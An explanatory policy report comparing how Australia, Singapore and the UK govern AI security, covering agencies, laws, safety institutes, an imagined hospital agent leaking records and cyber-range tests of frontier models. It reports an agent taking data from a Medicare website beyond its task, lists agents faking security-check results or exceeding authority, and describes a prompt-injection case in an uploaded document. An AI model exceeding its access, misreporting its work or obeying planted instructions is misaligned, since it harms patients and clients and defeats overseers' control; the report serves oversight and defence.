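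Private companies can ignore this advice, but government departments have less freedom, because Home Affairs uses the Protective Security Policy Framework to make them adopt the security standards that ASD sets. The framework's requirements also cover how a department authorises an AI system. In 2026 Home Affairs used it to warn departments about frontier AI. The framework's *Policy Advisory* predicts a "vulnerability storm", in which attackers exploit old systems and known flaws faster than before, and refers departments to ASD's Essential Eight, a list of basic controls such as prompt software updates and regular backups.

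iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that Home Affairs also told departments they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. The American debate about giving CISA access to Claude Mythos Preview concerned a different need, since CISA looks after networks across the civilian government, while an Australian department looks after only its own. By November, Home Affairs minister Tony Burke was saying that the government itself had to use AI to find flaws before others did.

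Departments largely assess their own compliance with these rules. The national audit office, ANAO, found that 82% of the entities covered reported having an incident response plan, and 71% rated themselves at the second maturity level for backups. The same audit examined how two agencies managed cyber incidents. One of them, Services Australia, which pays welfare and health benefits, agreed to ten recommendations for improvement. An AI agent got into one of Services Australia's websites in June 2026.

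The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives Home Affairs its authority over private companies. It covers assets such as power stations, banks, data centres and larger hospitals, and requires many of their owners to report serious cyber incidents. In an extreme case, Home Affairs relies on ASD's staff to intervene in a company's network. The Home Affairs minister can authorise this if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

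The government created the post of National Cyber Security Coordinator in 2023 and placed it in Home Affairs. The coordinator works between the department and ASD, bringing agencies together during a major incident and dealing with the organisation under attack, but does not run ASD. The Cyber Security Act 2024 encourages victims to speak openly by limiting what officials may do with information that a victim volunteers to the coordinator.

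### What the National AI Plan assigned

In 2024 the government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which might have led to a general AI law. The Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, then asked the government to pause that work until it knew which risks existing regulators could handle. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law instead.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, leaves agencies and regulators responsible for identifying and dealing with AI harms in their own fields. The Australian AI Safety Institute monitors and tests new models and shares what it learns with those agencies and regulators. Regulators that find gaps in the law report them to the institute. Home Affairs leads policy on AI and national security, and works with the intelligence agencies and the police on the most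 serious risks. It has also coordinated a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology.

Many other bodies keep a part under this arrangement:

- The Digital Transformation Agency writes the policy on responsible use of AI in government. A department that wants a chatbot must therefore meet that agency's rules on transparency and accountability as well as Home Affairs' rules on security.
- The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, enforces the Privacy Act.
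- The eSafety Commissioner enforces industry codes against online harm, including harm done with AI.
- Financial regulators advise banks and insurers on AI, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical device software.

The case for dividing the work this way is that a regulator of medical devices understands hospitals better than a new AI agency would. The division also let the government act without first passing a law. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) set out the same approach, which combines continued review of existing laws with the new institute and work abroad.

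The plan's weakness is that it mostly assigns responsibility by use. A bank's chatbot has a regulator because a bank uses it, but no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a particular use, even though the model can already break into networks. The institute can study such a model and Home Affairs can make policy about it, but neither gained power over the company that built it.

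The plan is also vague about emergencies. In a major AI incident, officials are to follow the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, the general policy for all crises. The government promised to consider how harms from AI fit into the framework, but it was still reviewing its crisis arrangements about nine months later, when OpenAI told it of a real case.

### From the Seoul commitment to a working institute

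Australia signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in May 2024. Nearly a year later, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) argued that Australia was the only signatory that had not met its commitments, because it had no institute. It is debatable how firm those commitments were. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page describes the declaration more loosely, as a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety.

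The government announced the institute in November 2025, about a week before it published the National AI Plan, and the institute began work in 2026. On 25 May 2026 it signed a memorandum with the UK AISI to share information about frontier models, research findings and testing methods. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the two may exchange staff. This matters more to the Australian institute, which was new and much smaller. The UK AISI had been testing frontier models since 2023.

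In July, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, gave the fullest public account of the institute's work. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reports that he called the institute "a national testing capability", but questions whether A$29.4 million over four years will be enough. The institute's head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. Its early projects included research with CSIRO, the national science agency, on how to make AI agents follow their users' aims, and a study with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, of how agents interact.

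That study became the institute's first publication in August. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the study sorts situations by how much control anyone has over the agents involved. One organisation may govern them all, several may govern them under shared arrangements, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules. For each situation, the study sets out what can go wrong, who could prevent it, and where nobody can currently act. The study is useful, but it does not test a new frontier model. The institute has taken part in joint tests with other countries, including one on whether agents leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks, and it has agreements with some frontier developers.

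The institute aims to test models, support regulators and agencies, and influence how AI develops and how governments manage it. People sometimes call it a watchdog, which is wrong because it cannot demand a model from a company, fine anyone or stop a release. The confusion may come partly from the National AI Plan, under which the institute gives regulators advice to help ensure that companies obey the law, but the regulators would still have to enforce that law.

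On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a separate AI safety regulator, which The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) called a watchdog. The regulator would penalise developers that break mandatory security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Officials said the Australian AISI would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The institute would still have no powers of its own, but its position would improve because a developer that refused a test would risk a penalty from the regulator. The government plans to bring the legislation to Parliament in 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

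### A hospital finds that an AI agent has leaked patient records

Suppose a private hospital with an intensive care unit uses an AI agent to write discharge letters and send them to family doctors. Staff find that the agent has been copying patient records to an outside website. Nobody broke in, and the hospital had given the agent permission to read the records. The case is plausible. The Medical Republic's *AI cybercrime has arrived, and health is most at risk* reports that investigators keep finding health services have exposed sensitive information through the prompts and documents they give to AI tools.

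The hospital must first switch off the agent, keep its logs and call the supplier, and then work out whom in government to tell.

| When | Whom the hospital contacts | Must or may |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 hours if the incident seriously disrupts services, or 72 hours if it has a lesser effect, such as exposing confidential data | ASD | Must, if the leak counts as a cyber security incident under the critical infrastructure law |
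| As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | The national privacy regulator and the affected patients | Must, if serious harm to a patient is likely |
| As soon as practicable | The Australian Digital Health Agency | Must, if the leak involves the national My Health Record system |
| At any point | National Cyber Security Coordinator | May, and should if the leak is large |
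| At any point | Police | May, if somebody seems to have committed a crime |
| At any point | Australian AISI | May |

The first row is the hardest to apply. The critical infrastructure law covers hospitals with a general intensive care unit, but it defines a cyber security incident as one involving unauthorised access, modification or interference. A lawyer could argue that an agent with permission to read the records did nothing unauthorised when it opened them, and that only its later copying matters. A sensible hospital would report to ASD anyway, but it might lose time deciding, and the shortest reporting deadline is 12 hours.

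A public hospital deals with different agencies because the states run public hospitals, and their own privacy laws generally apply in place of the national one. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) describes health regulation as "a complex network" of state and national legislation. In New South Wales, a public hospital would notify the state's Privacy Commissioner and work with the state health department. The duty to report to ASD still applies if the hospital has an intensive care unit.

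In an earlier leak in New South Wales, notification took almost seven months. Personal data about applicants to a state housing programme went into ChatGPT in March 2025. The agency in charge, the NSW Reconstruction Authority, told the public and notified the Privacy Commissioner on 6 October, according to the AI Incident Database.

The hospital is in charge of stopping the leak and looking after its patients. ASD can help with the technical work. The privacy regulator checks whether the hospital has told the right people and can investigate how the leak happened. It can also settle a case by accepting a binding promise to improve. iTnews' *Health breached privacy law in open data bungle* describes one such settlement, made after the national health department published a dataset that exposed some patients to a small risk of identification. If the leak spread to many hospitals, the National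 Cyber Security Coordinator would coordinate the national agencies, but each hospital would remain responsible for its own systems.

These arrangements deal quite well with the leaked records but less well with the agent. Other hospitals may have bought the same product and not know that it is leaking. ASD could warn them, and the Australian AISI could test the agent to find out why it behaved as it did, but no law requires either to do so. The Therapeutic Goods Administration could act if the agent were a medical device, but software that writes and sends letters probably isn't one. Even if everyone the hospital called did their job properly, other hospitals might not be warned.

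### Risks that nobody owns

Some Australian critics saw this problem before the institute existed. The central complaint in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) was that "no one is responsible for understanding and addressing the risks of general-purpose AI." The article accepted that existing regulators had most AI risks under control. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration covers medical devices containing AI, and the aviation safety authority covers aircraft systems. The complaint was about the remaining risks, especially unlikely disasters that begin with the model itself and could strike any sector.

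The critics had five dangers in mind:

- An agent does a task badly and hides the fact, for example by inventing the results of a security check.
- An agent pursues a goal its user never set, or goes beyond its authority.
- Somebody removes the safeguards from an open model.
- A model gives ordinary people dangerous skills, such as how to carry out an advanced cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
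- A developer loses control of a model altogether.

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on AI risk, asked 64 experts to assess each danger. They gave the fourth the highest priority and thought it 40–50% likely to cause at least moderate harm (more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in losses) in Australia within five years. They put loss of control at 10–20%. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) lists its typical severity as catastrophic, with more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses. Between 78% and 93% of the experts considered the government's measures inadequate, depending on the danger.

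The survey's probabilities deserve little weight, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the chance that a laboratory loses control of a model, and the charity that ran the survey already wanted an AI law and a safety institute. The complaint about unclear responsibility doesn't depend on those probabilities. In September 2025 it was unclear which official would have to act if a general-purpose model turned out to be dangerous. The critics also pointed out that the critical infrastructure law covered AI infrastructure only where it served government or other critical infrastructure.

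The National AI Plan, published three months later, dealt with part of this complaint. The institute now had the job of understanding general-purpose models, and Home Affairs led policy on the national security risks. The second half of the complaint, about addressing the risks, remained because neither body could make a foreign developer fix a model or report what it had done.

Good Ancestors had illustrated the second danger with an imagined agent that is asked to do market research and breaks into confidential databases to get the information. A real case soon followed, on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent took information from a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia. It was doing an internet research task, according to the *Terms of Reference* that PM&C, the prime minister's department, issued for a review of the incident. OpenAI told the government in September. Chetan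 Arora, a software specialist quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), said the message "landed in a generic inbox". Albanese said there was no indication that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* supports the critics on an important point. It found that Australia's procedures for cyber incidents work for deliberate attacks, but that officials had not designed them for an incident like this one. Agencies were unsure whether it was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider early what it meant for policy and regulation across government. The reviewers wanted the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator to share information better. They also wanted every agency that leads on a type of crisis to reassess its plans, since AI could change the likelihood and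 consequences of more than cyberattacks.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though several ask it only to consider or explore a change. The planned regulator would go further. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it would enforce standards on every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. Developers would have to identify and manage serious risks and quickly report models that misbehave. The regulator would be the first body responsible for the developer's conduct. Arora welcomed the plan but pointed out that reports come only after a breach. He wants every deployed agent to have written limits on what it may do unsupervised, and a rule that it stops and asks when a system denies it access. The hospital would need another rule, because its agent already had permission to read the records.

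## How Singapore divides the work between IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency

In Singapore, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) oversees the two agencies that give companies most of their official advice on AI, whereas Australia's three main bodies for AI security answer to three ministers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) promotes and regulates the digital economy and writes the country's frameworks for using AI responsibly. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises on protecting AI systems from attackers and can give orders to the owners of critical computer systems. Several bodies outside the ministry also have a part in AI security.

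### IMDA's frameworks and testing tools

IMDA works mainly through advice. Its Model AI Governance Frameworks cover who in an organisation should be responsible for an AI system, how to check the system and what to tell the people it affects. The 2020 edition dealt with traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. A 2024 framework extended the advice to generative AI and made security one of its core elements, according to *AI* (2025), an article in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. IMDA added a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

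Companies can ignore this advice without breaking any rule, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA also leads work on AI Verify, a set of tools that companies use to test their own AI systems. The software can measure, for example, whether a model treats groups of people differently or whether small changes to the input disrupt its answers. The company's staff also answer questions about how they manage the system. The company gets a report it can show to customers, but there is no official pass mark. According to ETHOS, a foundation with more than 60 members, including Google, IBM and the Singaporean bank DBS, helps develop the tools. IMDA has since published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New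 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says guidelines for testing agents will follow.

IMDA's tests differ from the ones NIST's testing centre runs in the United States. A bank can use IMDA's tools to check whether its chatbot leaks customer data, but not whether the underlying model could hack into another bank's systems.

IMDA does have strong legal power over personal data, because it includes the Personal Data Protection Commission, which regulates how companies handle that data. A company that concludes it has had a serious breach must notify the commission within three days, and the commission can fine it. If an AI agent at a private hospital leaked patient records, as in the Australian example, IMDA, which wrote the advice on agents, could also investigate the leak.

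### The Cyber Security Agency's advice and its legal powers

The Cyber Security Agency published its guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. Its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) sets out the security work for each of five stages in a system's life. During planning, the owner assesses the risks. During development, the owner protects the data and the model and checks suppliers. Before and during deployment, the owner secures the infrastructure, tests the system by having people attack it, and prepares for incidents. The owner then watches for unusual behaviour and gives outsiders a way to report flaws. At the end of the system's life, the owner disposes of the data and the model safely.

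The Cyber Security Agency based its guidelines partly on foreign work, including joint British and American guidelines and NIST's risk management framework. Companies that operate in several countries are therefore less likely to meet conflicting advice. The agency "strongly encouraged" organisations to adopt its guidelines but did not require them to.

The Cyber Security Agency's powers come from the Cybersecurity Act 2018. Its chief executive is also the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, who can designate a computer system as critical information infrastructure if an essential service, such as power, water or health care, depends on it. The system's owner must then follow the commissioner's codes and directions, assess its risks every year and have an auditor check its compliance at least every two years. The owner must also report certain incidents within two hours of learning of them, compared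 with 12 hours for the most serious incidents in Australia.

The commissioner can also investigate attacks on systems that are not critical. In serious cases, investigators can order the owner to take steps such as disconnecting infected computers. Parliament amended the Act in 2024, partly so that it could cover major cloud and data centre providers.

The Act covers an AI agent that helps to run a power station, because the agent is part of a critical system, but it does not normally cover a shop's chatbot. The Act gives the commissioner no general power to stop a developer from releasing a model. Singapore has so far relied on persuading the companies behind the frontier models of 2026. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that Singapore and several other countries have asked these companies to be more open.

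Organisations without critical systems can get practical help from the Cyber Security Agency. In October 2026 it launched a service that blocks known malware and phishing sites. *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware* (Chee, 2026) describes the service as part of a new national strategy. The day after the launch, the agency announced a helpline for organisations, listed in its *Press Releases*. A small firm that thinks somebody has attacked its AI system can call this helpline first.

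### The other bodies with a part

| Body | Where it belongs | Its part in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | MDDI | Writes AI governance frameworks, develops testing tools and houses the privacy regulator |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Prime Minister's Office, under MDDI's management | Advises on securing AI, protects critical systems and responds to attacks |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Researches AI safety and tests models with institutes abroad |
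| Government Technology Agency (GovTech) | MDDI | Builds and protects the government's digital services |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Its own board, usually with a senior minister in the chair | Sets and enforces rules on technology risk for banks and insurers |
| Defence Science and Technology Agency | Ministry of Defence | Develops and buys technology for the armed forces |
| Home Team Science and Technology Agency | Ministry of Home Affairs | Does the same for the police, border control and civil defence |

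Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre its AI Safety Institute in 2024. Like Australia's institute, it cannot require a company to provide a model. MDDI mentions the institute mainly as a way to work with other countries. This makes sense for a country with no frontier developer of its own, because joint tests give its researchers experience with models that other governments are also studying.

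GovTech's work overlaps with that of both main agencies. It has written its own framework for the risks of AI agents, which IMDA used as a source. ETHOS describes how GovTech and the police use AI to find scam websites. The AI assesses each site first, so officers have fewer to examine.

The Monetary Authority has the strongest powers over its sector. It already requires banks to report serious technology failures within an hour of discovering them, and in November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk across the financial industry. A bank that deploys an agent must therefore consider the Monetary Authority's rules as well as the advice from IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency.

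### Two documents on AI agents

The Cyber Security Agency and IMDA began giving advice on AI agents within three months of each other. On 22 October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency (2025) released a draft addendum to its AI guidelines and invited comments until the end of the year. IMDA launched its framework on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), IMDA updated the framework on 20 May with company case studies and more guidance on third-party agents and on systems that combine several agents. The Cyber Security Agency published the final addendum in June.

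| | IMDA's framework | Cyber Security Agency's addendum (as drafted) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is an agent suitable for this job, and who is accountable for it? | How could somebody attack the agent, and how can the owner prevent it? |
| Main readers | Leaders, product teams, security teams and users | System owners and their security staff |
| Method | Weigh likelihood against impact, limit what the agent can do and decide where people must approve its actions | Map the agent's workflow, find the places an attacker could exploit and choose controls for each stage of development |
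| Harm without an attacker | Covers mistakes, unfair decisions and accidental leaks | Largely outside its subject |
| Examples | Companies' own experience, added in May | Coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

An insurer might want an agent to sign up new clients. The agent would read the documents applicants upload, check them against the company's records and open an account.

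IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts with the question of whether this job is suitable for an agent. The possible impact is high because the agent handles personal data, can change the insurer's records and may send emails that nobody can recall. Mistakes are less likely if the agent follows a fixed procedure than if it decides each step itself, but reading documents from strangers exposes it to attack. If the insurer goes ahead, it should give the agent only the tools and data the job requires. The agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person or department, so that the insurer can trace what it did. As a rule, employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

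The insurer must then decide which of the agent's actions a person has to approve, such as opening an account or sending a message. IMDA warns that people tend to approve requests automatically once a system has worked well for a while. It therefore recommends short, clear requests, training in how agents typically fail and regular checks on whether people are really reviewing what they approve. The insurer should also test the agent before use, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.

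The addendum is more useful for working out how an applicant could attack the agent. Suppose an applicant uploads a document containing a hidden instruction to send other clients' details to an outside address. IMDA refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency's draft for a technique called taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. The insurer would mark the document as untrusted and trace where its contents could go, perhaps from the model into the agent's memory and then to the email tool. The insurer could then add a control at each point, such as blocking the agent from sending email while it processes an application.

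The insurer needs both documents. If it used only IMDA's, it would know when to ask for human approval but might miss that the hidden instruction stayed in the agent's memory and affected the next application. With only the addendum, it might build an agent that resists attack but sends out private data because it doesn't recognise the data as sensitive. IMDA's framework lists such accidental leaks alongside those caused by attackers. The agent in the Australian hospital leaked records without any attacker, so IMDA's advice on limiting an agent's access would probably have been more useful to the hospital than the addendum.

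The two documents overlap on access limits, testing and monitoring. They are unlikely to contradict each other on the basics, because IMDA took much of its description of agents from the Cyber Security Agency's draft. IMDA adapted the agency's definition of agentic AI and its account of the weaknesses agents inherit from ordinary software and language models, and drew partly on the agency's diagram of an agent's components. The draft could not cite IMDA's framework, which came out later.

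Singapore's division of work between IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency is fairly good, but it leaves companies with extra work. Both agencies revised their advice in mid-2026, a few weeks apart, so a company that checked only one agency's advice might have relied on an old version of the other's. A large insurer has staff to follow such changes, but a small clinic that buys a ready-made AI agent would be better off with one short guide covering both agencies' advice.

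### One ministry and probably one minister

Singapore is fragmented in the limited sense that more than one agency works on the same national need, and it has about as many agencies involved in AI security as Australia does. Fragmentation is more serious when agencies work separately and nobody can make them agree, but it is hard to argue that this is true of IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency.

MDDI oversees IMDA directly. It also manages the Cyber Security Agency, although the agency is formally part of the Prime Minister's Office, according to the agency's *Retirement and Appointment of Chief Executive of Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026). Josephine Teo was both minister for digital development and information and minister in charge of cyber security in October 2025, when she announced the Cyber Security Agency's draft on agents. She launched IMDA's framework in January 2026.

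Teo was still the digital minister on 17 November 2026, when CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported her response to new American limits on chip sales to Singapore. It is less certain that she still had the cyber security title. Her ministry announced the Cyber Security Agency's new chief executive in June, which suggests the arrangement had not changed by then.

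K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security and home affairs minister, also has a large part in cyber security. He presented the new cyber security strategy in October 2026. CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) quotes his aim of acting earlier and at national scale against attacks that use AI. He was already the coordinating minister in 2025, when Teo was in charge of cyber security, so his presenting the strategy doesn't mean that he has taken over her portfolio. But an AI security problem that threatens the whole country would probably involve both ministers.

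Singapore's agencies rarely argue in public, so outsiders have to infer how they settle disputes from who reports to whom. If IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency disagreed about their advice on agents, senior officials at MDDI could settle it, or the minister could if they failed. A dispute with the Monetary Authority or the Ministry of Defence would have to go higher, to the cabinet or the prime minister. Shanmugam could help resolve a dispute about national security.

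Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs the newest central body, the National AI Council, which has provided strategic direction on AI since February 2026, according to MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). Its members include the deputy prime minister and the health minister, Mothership (2026) reported. The council leads projects to increase the use of AI in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care. Wong did not set it up to run AI security, but it could discuss a security dispute that held up one of these projects.

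### Central direction with divided execution

The best argument for Singapore's arrangement is that ministers can set a common direction while each agency does the work it knows. IMDA understands how companies build and sell digital products. The Cyber Security Agency deals with attacks and has led the response to serious ones, including an espionage campaign against critical infrastructure by the group UNC3886. A merger would bring both kinds of expertise together, but it would take up managers' time, and the privacy regulator or the telecoms staff might not fit well in the new organisation. The documents on AI agents show that the two agencies can share ideas without merging.

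The arrangement also assigns most of the urgent tasks to specific agencies. The Cyber Security Agency must look after critical systems and take reports of attacks on them, GovTech protects government services, and the Monetary Authority supervises banks. The arrangement is weakest on model testing. IMDA offers tools and the AI Safety Institute does research, but neither has a duty to test a new frontier model before people in Singapore start using it. Having one minister over both main agencies makes it easier to decide who should do this testing, but does not give anyone the duty to do it.

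Central direction also has a drawback. When he announced the council, Wong said that research, regulation and investment promotion should "pull in the same direction", according to TechNode Global (2026). Such coordination helps companies that want quick, consistent decisions. But a security agency sometimes has to object to a product that the rest of the government wants to promote. If the same minister is responsible for both the growth of the digital economy and its security, the disagreement may be settled in private, and outsiders will not know whether the security concern was considered fairly. In the United States, critics could at least see that CISA was missing from the White House task force's plans.

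### Whether other countries could copy it

Singapore's size may explain much of the cooperation, because when two agencies disagree, their leaders may well have worked together before or done each other's jobs. Gwenda Fong, who became chief executive of the Cyber Security Agency in July 2026, had worked there from 2017 to 2022. She then spent about a year at IMDA and more than three years as a deputy secretary at MDDI. Earlier, she worked at the health and defence ministries and at the Defence Science and Technology Agency. Her predecessor, David Koh, ran the Cyber Security Agency for 11 years and also held a senior post at MDDI for more than four of those years.

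These two careers show that Singapore has ways of coordinating that don't appear in an organisation chart, so a larger country could copy its formal structure and get much less cooperation. Two careers are not enough to prove that personal ties make the system work. Officials who know each other well can still compete for money and attention, and they may be slow to question a shared assumption.

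Singapore also has only one level of government. Australia's states run public hospitals and have their own privacy laws, so a national minister could not settle every question about an AI agent that leaks patient records. The same party has governed Singapore since independence, which makes it easier to keep an arrangement in place for many years. Singapore also has no frontier developer, so its ministers have not had to decide whether to block a domestic company's most valuable product.

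Some of Singapore's methods don't depend on its size. Any two agencies can agree on a definition of an AI agent, refer readers to each other's guidance and publish updates on the same day. Putting both under one minister is harder. An American president could tell NIST and CISA to write joint advice on AI agents, but NIST would still answer to the commerce secretary and CISA to the homeland security secretary. Moving either agency to the other's department would probably require an act of Congress.

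## What the UK AI Security Institute does and what it leaves to others

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests frontier models. People who want a dedicated AI security body often point to it. It is older than the Australian and Singaporean institutes, and it still publishes results for named models, which its American counterpart has stopped doing. But it can't order companies to do anything, and a British hospital under attack would call a different agency.

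### From a taskforce to a security institute

The UK government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to study the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. After an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the institute as the world's first government-backed AI safety body.

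Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also added a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). eWeek reported that the institute would not focus on bias or free speech, although Kyle said its work would not change.

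The institute changed less than its new name suggests. When a minister listed its subjects for the House of Lords in October 2025, they still included risks from autonomous systems, which are a matter of AI safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and dealings with the institute were moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The government's page, *AI Security Institute*, now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also moved there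 and gained a seat in cabinet.

According to eWeek, the government planned in 2024 to use an AI bill to make the institute an "arm's length" body, further from ministers. The institute is still inside a ministry. Its closeness to the prime minister should help it get attention for an alarming result, but it also lets ministers change the institute's priorities without asking Parliament, as Kyle did in 2025.

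The institute had recruited more than 100 technical staff by 2025, including researchers from leading AI companies. Its leaders have also come from government. The encyclopaedia entry *AI Security Institute* names Adam Beaumont as interim director in early 2026 and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, as chief technology officer. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. By December, Henry de Zoete was chief executive.

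### Access by agreement

The institute tests models before release only when their developers agree. Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and OpenAI published its safety document for the model four days later, on 17 November. That left little time to change the model, though the institute may have told OpenAI about early results during the test.

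To find out how well the model can hack, the institute also needs the developer to provide a version that the public never gets, with the safeguards switched off. The commercial version normally refuses to help with hacking, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals work. The result matters to the public because users sometimes find ways around the safeguards, and a thief who stole the model's weights could try to remove them.

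Ministers have repeatedly declined to write this access into law. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament). When an MP told the Commons in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were insufficient, a minister again cited rules at the point of use, along with new powers to bring chatbots under the law on illegal content (Westminster Brief). By September the government had changed its position slightly, rejecting a bill to ban superintelligent AI but saying it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

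Regulation at the point of use doesn't cover a general-purpose model that no bank or hospital has yet bought. Australia's planned regulator is meant to fill this gap.

### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where a person or an AI model can carry out an attack without harming anyone. The UK AISI also uses smaller capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. But these challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

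The Last Ones was the first range that any model completed. It imitates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial scouting to full takeover, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Testers give the model access to the network, tell it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model then has to explore the network on its own, choose a line of attack and try something else when that fails. A run counts as a solution only if the model completes the whole attack, but the institute also records how many steps the model reached in each unsuccessful run.

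Mythos Preview solved the range in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. If the institute had recorded only complete solutions, Opus 4.6 would have looked as harmless as a model that failed at the first step.

The Last Ones was an easy target. The institute had planted a route for the attacker to find, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

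A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a power station.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

| Range | Model | Result published | Runs solved | Median time and cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
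| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

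*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May results. The rise from three solutions to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models would differ by that much about a third of the time. The first solutions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence.

The institute has also had trouble predicting how fast AI's hacking abilities will improve. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

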